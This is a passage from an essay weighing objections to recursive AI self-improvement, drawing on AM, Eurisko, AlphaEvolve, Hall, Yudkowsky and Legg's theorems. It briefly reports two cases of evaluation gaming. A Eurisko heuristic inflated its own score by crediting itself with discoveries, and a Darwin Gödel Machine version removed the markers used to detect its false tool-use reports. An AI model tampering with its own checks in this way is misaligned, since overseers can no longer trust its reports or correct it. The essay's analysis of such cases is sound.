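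Within a couple of hours, AM had defined about 300 new concepts, half of them already well known to mathematicians. It also proposed, but had no means of proving, that every number has a unique set of prime factors and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

After AM's first 200 or so discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed the heuristics. He had written them for sets, and they became less useful as AM moved into number theory, but AM could not invent new ones. When he added some by hand, the success rate rose slightly.

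Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt Lenat's programs, found another cause. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traced AM's move from sets to numbers to a single heuristic. AM had one test for whether two lists were identical and another for whether they had the same length. The heuristic combined these into an operation that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so any list of five items became five Ts. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers".

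Much of the meaning therefore came from Lenat. The heuristic also recognised only a few simple ways of grouping lists, and a row of Ts had no structure it could work on, so the heuristic never produced anything again. Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if its new concepts can feed back into the process that created them. AM's failure is poor evidence for a general law, because this is a specific reason why it stopped making discoveries, and a designer might be able to fix it.

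### Eurisko and the rules that changed rules

Lenat's remedy was to let the program work on its own heuristics. Eurisko, which he began in 1976, stored each heuristic as a record with slots, just as it stored any other concept, so heuristics could modify each other.

This proved much harder than he had expected. AM had made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a good mathematical definition often gave another good one. But a small change to a heuristic written in LISP nearly always gave nonsense. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the choice of representation is crucial to discovery. Lenat therefore designed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, so that small changes usually made sense.

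In one episode, Eurisko improved its own method of improvement. It had a heuristic for generalising any rule with a good record, and it applied this to a rule called H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but the rule was never actually relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. After further trials, it kept one that forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, along with a variant of another.

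Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science fiction war game whose players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, and Eurisko simulated battles between fleets of its own design, running about 10,000 battles by Johnson's account. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of the opponent's 20, and it won the tournament.

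The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and released the final version only about a week before the event. Eurisko won again because many of its general heuristics still applied. One of them recommended designs that were nearly as extreme as the rules allowed.

By his own account, Lenat stepped in after every 12 hours or so of running time to delete heuristics he thought were bad and reward those he liked. He credited the victory 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko. Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

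Eurisko's results outside the game were mixed. It found a useful new component for three-dimensional computer chips. In 500 hours of elementary mathematics, it considered about 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to the subject.

Sceptics later questioned how much of the work Eurisko had done, since they could not examine the program. *Doug Lenat’s source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code for both programs has turned up in public archives, so people can at least check now.

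Sotala saw Eurisko as a promising start and stressed that what it learned in the first tournament helped it win the second. Hall reported that critics used Eurisko as evidence that self-improvement bogs down. Both accounts are accurate. Eurisko's improvements did build on each other for a time, which a strict version of the bootstrap fallacy would not lead us to expect, but Lenat had to keep the process on track.

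Hall thought evolution gave a reason to expect better programs. Like AM, evolution searches for new structures and builds on what it finds, and each addition makes the space of possibilities larger. If that growth were enough to stop a search, evolution would have stopped at single-celled life. Since it did not, Hall argued, there must be some way to keep such a search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy it. The argument is suggestive, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet.

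### Caplan's version and the reply from source code

The economist Bryan Caplan restated the objection without relying on old computer programs, in a 2013 Econlib post that followed the publication of a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Caplan pointed out that adults with high IQs typically do not get smarter with time, and that even very intelligent people who spend their careers studying intelligence do not seem to raise their own. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. He also expected any gains to shrink over time, which is an objection to premise 5.

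A reader called jsalvatier replied that a machine would have access to its own code, one of the advantages on Yudkowsky's list. This is the most direct reply to the objection. If intelligence researchers cannot alter a neuron, their failure to improve themselves is weak evidence of what they could do with better access.

But a program can have access to its code without understanding it. Eurisko is a good test of whether access is enough, because it had both access and a reason to use it. Lenat let Eurisko edit its own control procedures, hoping that it would improve them. These edits "always resulted in bugs", as Lenat put it, because Eurisko did not know enough about programming or learning. He compared a large program to an unstable equilibrium of thousands of parts, in which almost any random change causes an error.

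Lenat gave Eurisko code that he had divided into short pieces, each in a labelled slot. The label indicated what the piece was for, what form it should take and roughly how long it should run. Eurisko's changes to these pieces made sense almost every time, while its changes to large blocks of unexplained code almost never did.

Full access also let Eurisko damage its own evaluation system. One new heuristic quickly reached a score of nearly 999, close to the maximum. Lenat found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard against this trick, so Lenat eventually had to add a small core of code that they could not change.

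So the source-code reply identifies a real difference between humans and machines, but a smaller one than it sounds. A program benefits from access to its code if it understands what the parts do or can test many changes with little effort. Whether a mind can ever fully understand itself is a separate question.

Another reader, Carl, gave an answer that does not require the AI to understand its own workings. If people reach human-level AI through research and development, their methods already improve machine intelligence. Going beyond the human level means continuing the same work with faster and cheaper researchers. This avoids Caplan's comparison, since nobody has to upgrade their own mind, but it assumes that the methods keep working beyond the human level.

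### Culture as self-improvement

Other readers of Caplan's post argued that humans do improve themselves. Romeo Stevens counted pencil and paper, computers and well-run organisations as ways in which people have increased their own intelligence. Stephen R. Diamond noticed that the critics fell into two camps, and thought that Caplan had refuted one of them. The two replies conflict, because critics who gave the source-code reply accepted that humans do not improve themselves and explained why, while those who pointed to culture thought that humans do.

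Humans have improved themselves enormously if tools and institutions count. Writing made it easier to accumulate knowledge, which led to better instruments, which led to more knowledge. Hall gave most weight to the scientific community, which he thought had no upper limit on what it could learn.

This reply changes the subject of step 2 from individual people to civilisation. Civilisation's growth took thousands of years and needed enormous numbers of people, and the human brain changed very little during that time. The reply supports the idea that general intelligence can start a process of growth, but it gives no example of one mind quickly making itself smarter.

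Chollet drew the opposite conclusion from culture, arguing that civilisation is already a self-improving system, that its progress has been roughly linear, and that smarter AI will become one more part of that system. MIRI replied that world economic output has grown exponentially, which a linear process cannot explain. Yudkowsky also objected to treating all feedback loops alike. The chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is a feedback loop too, but it runs much faster than an economy.

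Yudkowsky is right that a slow loop does not rule out a fast one, but that does not establish that a fast one is possible. For culture to support the case for an explosion, AIs would have to do in much less time what human society did, and that depends on the advantages of speed and copying in premise 2.

### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

A third reply is to compare humans with their closest relatives. Hall noted that humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes and shared an ancestor about five million years ago. Perhaps 100,000 chimpanzees are left, a number that human births could match in about eight hours. Hall added that Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than ours, but their technology barely changed for 100,000 years.

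He thought only a difference in kind could explain such an extreme difference in results, and proposed that humans had acquired a general, unlimited ability to learn. MIRI's reply to Chollet uses the comparison more cautiously, to argue that we can't infer the limits of intelligence from the smartest members of one species. Judging by the smartest chimpanzees, we would wrongly conclude that nobody can walk on the Moon.

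That is a strong answer to anyone who treats the best human minds as an upper limit. Yudkowsky added the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about it. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players. But a program can practise Go without help because every game has a clear winner, while much of AI research can't be scored so quickly and reliably.

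The chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence that a mind can improve itself, because evolution redesigned the brain over millions of years and no ape did it deliberately. Hall's word "unlimited" also goes beyond his evidence, since a large but limited advantage, such as full language, could explain the same history. The comparison better supports premise 4, because it suggests that fairly small changes in design can have very large effects.

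### Self-improving programs since 2025

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, resembles Eurisko in outline. A person supplies a program to improve and an automatic test. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also produced a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it had slightly improved the process that produces them.

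The Darwin Gödel Machine, from researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, also appeared in May 2025. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but does not have to prove that a change is an improvement. It starts as a simple programming assistant built around a language model. The assistant rewrites parts of its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. The system keeps weaker versions too, because a mediocre design sometimes leads to a good one later.

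The program's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 percent to 50 percent. Its score on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, rose from 14.2 percent to 30.7 percent. The gains came from changes such as better file-editing tools. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the program improved how it used its intelligence without changing the main source of that intelligence.

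It also repeated one of Eurisko's failures. In an experiment meant to stop the assistant from falsely reporting that it had used its tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

The main advance over Eurisko is that the proposed changes are better. Lenat had to design a special language to make small edits meaningful. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code what a sensible edit looks like, and automatic tests catch many of its mistakes. The system can therefore make progress without fully understanding the code, which partly answers the objection that having access to code is not the same as understanding it.

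AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, which is stronger evidence for premise 1 than either of these systems. It now does a substantial part of the work of building better AI, though probably a smaller part than its share of the code, because researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, wait for computing time and interpret the results.

The bootstrap fallacy's prediction that self-improving programs must stall before they become useful is therefore wrong. Its claim about unlimited improvement remains untested, since people still choose the goals, supply the hardware and train the next model. The objection from human experience is right that general intelligence alone is not enough for self-improvement. But it gives little reason to expect AI to stall, because AI researchers do not have to make themselves smarter to build a smarter machine, and neither does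 an AI that joins them.

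## The objection that intelligence is unevenly distributed

Very few people could do an AI researcher's job, so an AI that matches a typical adult may not be able to do it either. This is a problem for premise 1, that a human-level AI can do AI research. Each mind is also better at some things than at others, so an AI could match people at most tasks and still be bad at research.

### Hall's threshold

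Hall believed that unlimited self-improvement was possible, but perhaps not for everyone. He suggested that the average human mind falls just short of universality, the level of learning ability that such self-improvement requires. He wrote that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which was consistent with roughly one percent of the population becoming scientists or engineers. One percent "was plenty", he argued, because our ancestors did not need everyone to innovate.

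If Hall was right, extra speed would not make up for a lack of ability. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on hardware of the same price would run 1,000 times as fast as a person and could produce a human's lifetime output in a couple of weeks. This assumes that computing power doubles every year. If it doubles every 18 months, the program would be about 100 times as fast and need about five months. Hall asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off.

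His match between IQ 140 and one percent is easy to check. Test designers scale IQ scores to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15. A score of 140 is therefore (140 − 100) / 15 = 2.67 standard deviations above average. The curve gives these shares:

| IQ score | People at or above it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 120 | 1 in 11 |
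| 135 | 1 in 102 |
| 140 | 1 in 260 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion |

Only about 0.4 percent of people reach an IQ of 140, and the top one percent starts at about 135. The error is small for a rough estimate. Hall's remark that people with IQs of "up to 200 or so" can exist is harder to defend, because on the modern scale we would expect only one such person in a population more than ten times that of the world in 2007. Scores that high usually come from old childhood tests that divided a child's mental age by their actual age.

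Even a perfect match would prove little, because the number of scientists depends on how many university places and research jobs a society pays for. The number has grown enormously since 1800 without any comparable change in the human brain. Hall also admitted in a footnote that some scientists and engineers probably fall below the top one percent, but he assumed that people in the top one percent who do other work balance them out. That may keep the head count accurate, but if people below the top one percent do research successfully, being in it is not a requirement.

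### What an IQ score shows

Among humans, IQ scores are informative because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. *General intelligence* (2018), an article on the science blog The Panda's Thumb, describes two studies in which Wendy Johnson and her colleagues gave the same people separate sets of tests and calculated *g* from each. The *g* scores from different sets nearly always correlated at 0.95 or higher, so *g* does not depend much on which tests researchers choose.

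However, Flynn writes in *Beyond the Flynn Effect* that IQ tests were never designed to measure critical acumen or wisdom. Hall likewise accepted that the tests measure skills that correlate with the ability to innovate, not the ability itself.

An IQ score is also only a ranking. A person who scores 140 did better than about 99.6 percent of people, but is not 40 percent more intelligent than average. The scale does not measure how much harder it would be to build a mind that scores 140 than one that scores 100.

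An IQ score means even less for a machine. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) accepts that IQ tests work well for humans but calls them "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a learning algorithm. Some tests include memory and arithmetic questions, which are trivial for a computer. An "AI of IQ 140" can therefore only mean an AI that does research about as well as a person with that score. Hall's threshold then becomes the claim that an AI as able as a research scientist could set off an explosion, while one as able as an average adult could not. That claim is plausible, but the IQ figures don't support it.

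### Whether one researcher is enough

Hall thought that even a research-level AI would not be enough by itself. He based this on the argument he found most compelling, which was about the scientific community. An individual stores new knowledge slowly, grows old and dies, while science continues. At any given time scientists share assumptions that limit what they can see, but over the centuries they have repeatedly replaced those assumptions.

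Often a maverick starts the change, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift, which contradicted the geology of his day. Hall used this to answer the argument from inductive bias. A learner may start from wrong assumptions and never escape them, but a community whose members think differently can try many sets of assumptions until one fits. A single researcher, even one who never aged and learned very fast, might become too set in their ways to make the next discovery.

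He concluded that self-improvement could not compound without limit until there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. This was one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff.

The obvious reply is that we could copy the first such AI, an advantage Sotala called "instant reproduction". Hall himself wrote that if we can build a human-level machine, we can build one that emulates the scientific community.

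Copying supplies the numbers Hall asked for, but his community was useful because its members differed, and identical copies may share their blind spots. Developers can add some variety by giving copies different instructions or training them on different material, though it is unclear whether this would produce a dissenter like Wegener.

In a later online conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he was once fairly convinced by the argument that AIs would shoot ahead because humans had shot ahead of other animals. He changed his mind because he thought part of the human rise came from a sharp change in culture, which would have no counterpart in AI training. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have advantages of their own, since human brains "don't scale and mesh".

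### Yudkowsky's scale of minds

Hall's threshold matters much less if the gap in intelligence between an average person and a scientist is tiny. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that it is in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

When people hear "intelligence", he wrote, they think of Einstein instead of humans, when they should compare humans with other species. Humans are far more intelligent than lizards, and *g* measures only the "millimetre height differences among a species of giants". The whole range from the village idiot to Einstein fits into "a small dot on the range from amoeba to human".

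He had a biological reason to think people are so alike. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If people inherit the genes independently, the share with all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An adaptation that is almost never complete gives little benefit, so evolution cannot build complex adaptations from genes that many members of the species lack. Each gene has to become nearly universal before others can depend on it. Scientists therefore do not have a complex mental organ that truck drivers lack.

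This does not refute Hall, because a small difference can decide who clears a threshold, as when two high jumpers differ by a centimetre and only one gets over the bar. But if the average person and the scientist have nearly the same design, developers who have built an AI equivalent to the average person should soon be able to build one equivalent to the scientist. An AI that stopped at the average level would then only delay an explosion.

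Yudkowsky described how this might look from outside. An AI passes the level of mice and then chimpanzees, and people keep calling it dumb because it can't speak fluently or write scientific papers. Then, within about a month, it goes from below the dullest human to above Einstein. He did not think this exact story was plausible, mainly because he doubted that self-improvement would be steady.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents the case against the small dot. It cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, and a university mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. The group also looked at how long AI had taken to cross the human range in particular skills. Chess programs took about forty years to rise from a rating of 1300, modest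 for a club player, to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go took over thirty years, the video game StarCraft about twenty, and classifying photographs only three.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, because Yudkowsky was comparing designs and AI Impacts was comparing performance. Runners' bodies have almost the same design, yet the fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

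Harmful mutations could explain how a shared design produces such different results. Everyone carries some, and people with fewer may have brains with fewer faults. The blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) lists this among the possible explanations. AI Impacts points out that although breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, this does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Differences between people are therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be to get an AI from average to brilliant.

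Recent history is better evidence. In 2021 language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong, and by late 2026 AI was proving conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. AI therefore took about five years to cross most of the human range in mathematics, much longer than Yudkowsky's month but much shorter than the decades it needed in chess and Go. Hall's threshold would matter most if AI stayed at the average human level for a long time, but that now looks unlikely in subjects like mathematics.

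### Whether "human-level" means anything

Two of the fourteen objections that Sotala answered in 2007, "Intelligence is not linear" and "There is no such thing as a human-equivalent AI", concern the unevenness of abilities within one mind. If they are right, no machine will ever be simply as intelligent as a human, and the argument for an explosion has no clear starting point.

Sotala conceded much of this. He wrote that humans and AIs will have different strengths, so there might never be a truly human-equivalent AI, just as there is no "bird-level flight". But he replied that rough equivalence is enough. No two adults have exactly the same abilities, yet people speak of adult-level intelligence and understand one another. He defined a superhuman intelligence as a mind at least roughly equal to humans at everything they can do and considerably better at much of it.

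This is a reasonable defence of ordinary speech, but it depends on a feature of human minds that machines may not share. Human abilities tend to go together, so a few tests reveal a good deal about what else a person can do. Even among humans the pattern has limits. Flynn notes that as IQ scores rose over the twentieth century, the gains on different parts of the test occurred independently. A machine could have one ability and none of the others, as a calculator does. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, goes further and argues that humans are not general intelligences, so people should stop treating AGI and human-level AI as the same thing.

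### The Legg–Hutter measure

Sotala also rejected the claim that intelligence cannot be put on a single scale, and cited the measure that Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2006. The measure is based on this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a whole world. At each turn the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The rewards from any one environment add up to at most 1.

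The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

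Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to reward agents for expecting the simplest explanation to be right, as people do. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, an intelligent person says 10, even though a more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It would collect almost all the reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue would do badly in the rest. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter's longer paper on the measure, compares Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to which rewards. The learner usually picks the action with the best record, and one time in ten it tries something at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can pick up basic patterns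 in almost any environment. The paper adds that if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help.

So one scale can rank very different minds. Using the ranking is harder, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that turning the measure into a practical test was "not straightforward". The ranking also depends on the computer language used to write the shortest programs. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but possibly a lot for simple ones.

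The weights are a bigger problem for the argument about self-improvement. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost every environment takes more than 100 bits to describe (about twelve letters of ordinary text), yet environments of 100 bits or fewer almost entirely determine an agent's score. An environment that consisted of an AI researcher's work would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent that went from useless to perfect in it would raise its score by less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is smaller than one part in a million trillion trillion.

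Like a decathlon score, the measure ranks systems by overall performance and does not show which is best at a particular task. Premise 1 is about one task, AI research. The measure can therefore be used to answer the objection that intelligence cannot be ranked, but it does not support Premise 1.

### Whether a self-improving AGI would stay general

Philip, a member of the AGI mailing list, asked what would happen to an AGI's balance of abilities once it began to improve. Most humans specialise as they grow up, and he asked whether an AGI might similarly turn itself into a "super-intelligent specialist" in whatever caught its attention early on. He wondered whether designers could prevent this by building in combinations of goals, such as curiosity and prudence.

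Pei, presumably Pei Wang, answered that it depends on what "intelligence" means. A self-improving system's behaviour will inevitably become specialised, because its initial goals guide it and its knowledge is limited. If intelligence is defined by what a system can do, the AGI will therefore gradually become a specialist. Pei defined intelligence by what a system can learn, and by that definition the AGI stays general, just as a baby is general even though it will never master every subject it could have studied.

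Legg and Hutter made a similar distinction. They wrote that being able to solve a hard problem at once is a matter of experience, whereas intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

The distinction allows a better version of premise 1. An AGI that cannot do AI research on its first day may still be able to learn it. But this reply works only if the machine can learn AI research to a high enough level, and Hall doubted that the average human could.

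Specialisation would not necessarily slow an explosion either. A machine that became extremely good at AI research and stopped doing anything else would still satisfy premise 1. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of specialised services rather than a single general agent. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex essay on the report, explains that such services would not improve themselves, but that people could build one or more of them to do AI research. The essay said that nobody had a reason to build a single AI for both translation and Go, but developers have since largely built general-purpose models. Drexler's idea still shows that advances in AI could lead to further advances without any one machine being human-level in every area.

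### Secretaries, truck drivers and programmers

Hall wrote that any reasonable extrapolation from the AI of 2007 implied that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He based this on the poor state of automatic programming.

Programmers adopted AI early. GitHub released its programming assistant Copilot in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT brought AI into ordinary office work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude.

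AI has gone even further in mathematics, which Hall's list did not mention. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

Until recently, the same kind of model could fail at tasks most people can manage. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. When it came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every game and that the leading models scored below 1 percent.

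By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The weakness was real, but most of it disappeared in eight months. The gap between the two scores also shows how much a model's apparent ability can depend on the software around it.

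AI still lags at physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Models built for robots can do better at a fixed job. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

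Driverless cars are the closest test of Hall's truck-driver example. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, and the company found that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) also reported that California had barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. The cars run on a system built for driving, so they are closer to narrow AI than to the human-level AI Hall had in mind.

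Hall was therefore wrong about the order. One likely reason is that programmers and mathematicians had left an enormous written record for models to learn from, and computers can check many programs and proofs automatically. Robots have far less recorded experience to learn from, and their mistakes waste time and break equipment.

This order supports premise 1. Programming and mathematics are two of the main skills in AI research, and AI became very good at both while it was still bad at controlling robot hands. A machine can help build its successor before it reaches human level at everything, and the leading companies' models are already doing so.

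Unevenness now matters more within research itself. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work on a project and does that part *s* times as fast. If the tasks have to follow one another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half the work on a project 100 times as fast, the project runs only about twice as fast. If it does 80 percent of the work at that speed, the project runs almost five times as fast. Even if the AI could program infinitely fast, the tasks it still did badly, such as choosing which experiments to run, would limit the project's speed.

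## Whether a mind can design one more complex than itself

Premise 4 is that a human-level AI can design an AI better than itself. Most machines make things simpler than themselves. A car factory, for example, is more complicated than a car. If minds followed the same pattern, each AI would design a slightly worse successor, and no explosion could begin, even if many fast copies worked on the problem.

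### Von Neumann's complexity barrier

John von Neumann thought this pattern holds only for machines below a certain complexity. In a book published in 1966, after his death, he describes "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative" (quoted in Yampolskiy 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Above that size, synthesis "can become explosive", and machines can build others more complex than themselves. According to Hall, von Neumann called this threshold the "complexity barrier", and his search for machines that could cross it led him to study self-reproduction.

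Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine avoids the need for a plan that includes a plan of itself, and so on forever. It uses a constructor that can build whatever machine a tape describes. The constructor first follows the tape as instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and puts the copy inside. Living cells do much the same with DNA. Since the constructor can follow any tape, a longer tape can make it build something more complicated than itself.

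Hall used an analogy to cells, which reproduce themselves even though no factory ever had. Someone who knew only factories could have argued that self-reproduction was impossible, just as critics of self-improving AI argued from programs that had stalled. Hall imagined that a mind might similarly contain a "concept constructor" and grow the way a young animal does. A small animal takes smaller bites than a large one, but given time it could eat all the same food.

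The analogy removes one reason for thinking premise 4 impossible, but it does not explain where the longer tape comes from. A dividing cell produces a cell about as complex as itself, and life became more complex through mutation and selection over billions of years. An AI would have to write the better tape itself, much faster than evolution did.

### Solomonoff induction and the missing ceiling

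Hall's more mathematical argument relied on Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method assumes a computer that can run any program and is given a series of coin flips as its program. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines the probability of some data as the chance that this computer's output begins with it. Coin flips are much more likely to produce a particular short program than a particular long one, so data that a short program can produce gets a high probability. To predict what comes next, the method combines the predictions of every program whose output matches the data so far, weighting each by the program's probability.

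Suppose the data is 010101 and, for simplicity, only two programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, so its next symbol is 0. A 20-bit program prints 010101 and then nothing but 1s. Their weights are 1/2¹⁰ and 1/2²⁰, a ratio of 1,024 to 1, so the method gives a 99.9 percent chance that the next symbol is 0. If a 1 appears instead, it rules out the first program, and the method then predicts only 1s.

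Given enough data, this method finds any pattern that a computer could produce. No computer can carry it out exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever print its next symbol. But a computer can try all programs up to a certain length for a certain number of steps, and a bigger computer can raise both limits. Hall therefore thought nobody could prove that learning must stop at some fixed level.

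That conclusion is about what is possible in principle. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, so a real computer quickly reaches its limit. Hall's argument also assumes that somebody supplies the next approximation, but premise 4 requires the machine to find it.

### Mahoney's argument from Legg's theorem

Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, argued on the AGI list in 2007 that a mind could not plan its own improvement. With one unstated assumption filled in, the argument runs:

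1. A smarter successor is more complex than its designer. (Mahoney left this unstated.)
2. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that an agent cannot predict, and so cannot understand, a system more complex than itself.
3. The designer therefore cannot know in advance whether a change will help.
4. So self-improvement must work by trial and error, as evolution does, and some of the altered copies will be worse.

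"Complexity" here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Legg and Hutter used the same measure to weight environments. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity.

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity *n*:

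If *p* learns every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ *n*, then K(*p*) ≥ *n* − *c*

K is the Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*. So a predictor that can learn everything up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of roughly *n* or more.

The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor guesses, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a brief instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Hall mentioned a similar construction, which forces the machine to try to "outwit itself", in a footnote explaining why no computable method could do everything that Solomonoff induction does.

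Mahoney's summary of the theorem was wrong. A simple predictor cannot learn *all* sequences more complex than itself, but Legg also proved that it can learn some of them. For example, a million coin flips followed by an endless row of zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million symbols.

The sequences that demand a complex predictor are also unusually slow to compute. Legg showed that a single short but extremely slow program can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. A sequence it cannot learn must repeatedly reach or exceed that limit. Computing the hundredth symbol in 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Legg noted that similar theorems hold when predictors have limited time, so a real AI will also encounter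 sequences it cannot learn. But this does not show that it would be unable to tell whether a new design is better.

The unstated assumption that a more intelligent mind must be more complex is also doubtful. Better programs are often simpler, as when a programmer replaces a long table of a ball's measured positions with the equation for its path. A designer also doesn't have to foresee everything a successor will do. The programmer of a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

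Other parts of the same paper support Mahoney's conclusion better. Since very general predictors must be very complex, Legg expected developing them to become "mainly an experimental endeavour". A second theorem sets a stricter limit. For any consistent set of axioms there is a complexity threshold, which Legg put at around 1,000 bits. For any level of complexity above that threshold, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist.

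So Mahoney had reason to expect experiments, but not to compare them to evolution. An engineer needs far fewer attempts than evolution does, because evolution makes random changes and an engineer tries changes that there is some reason to think will work.

### Self-improvement without outside information

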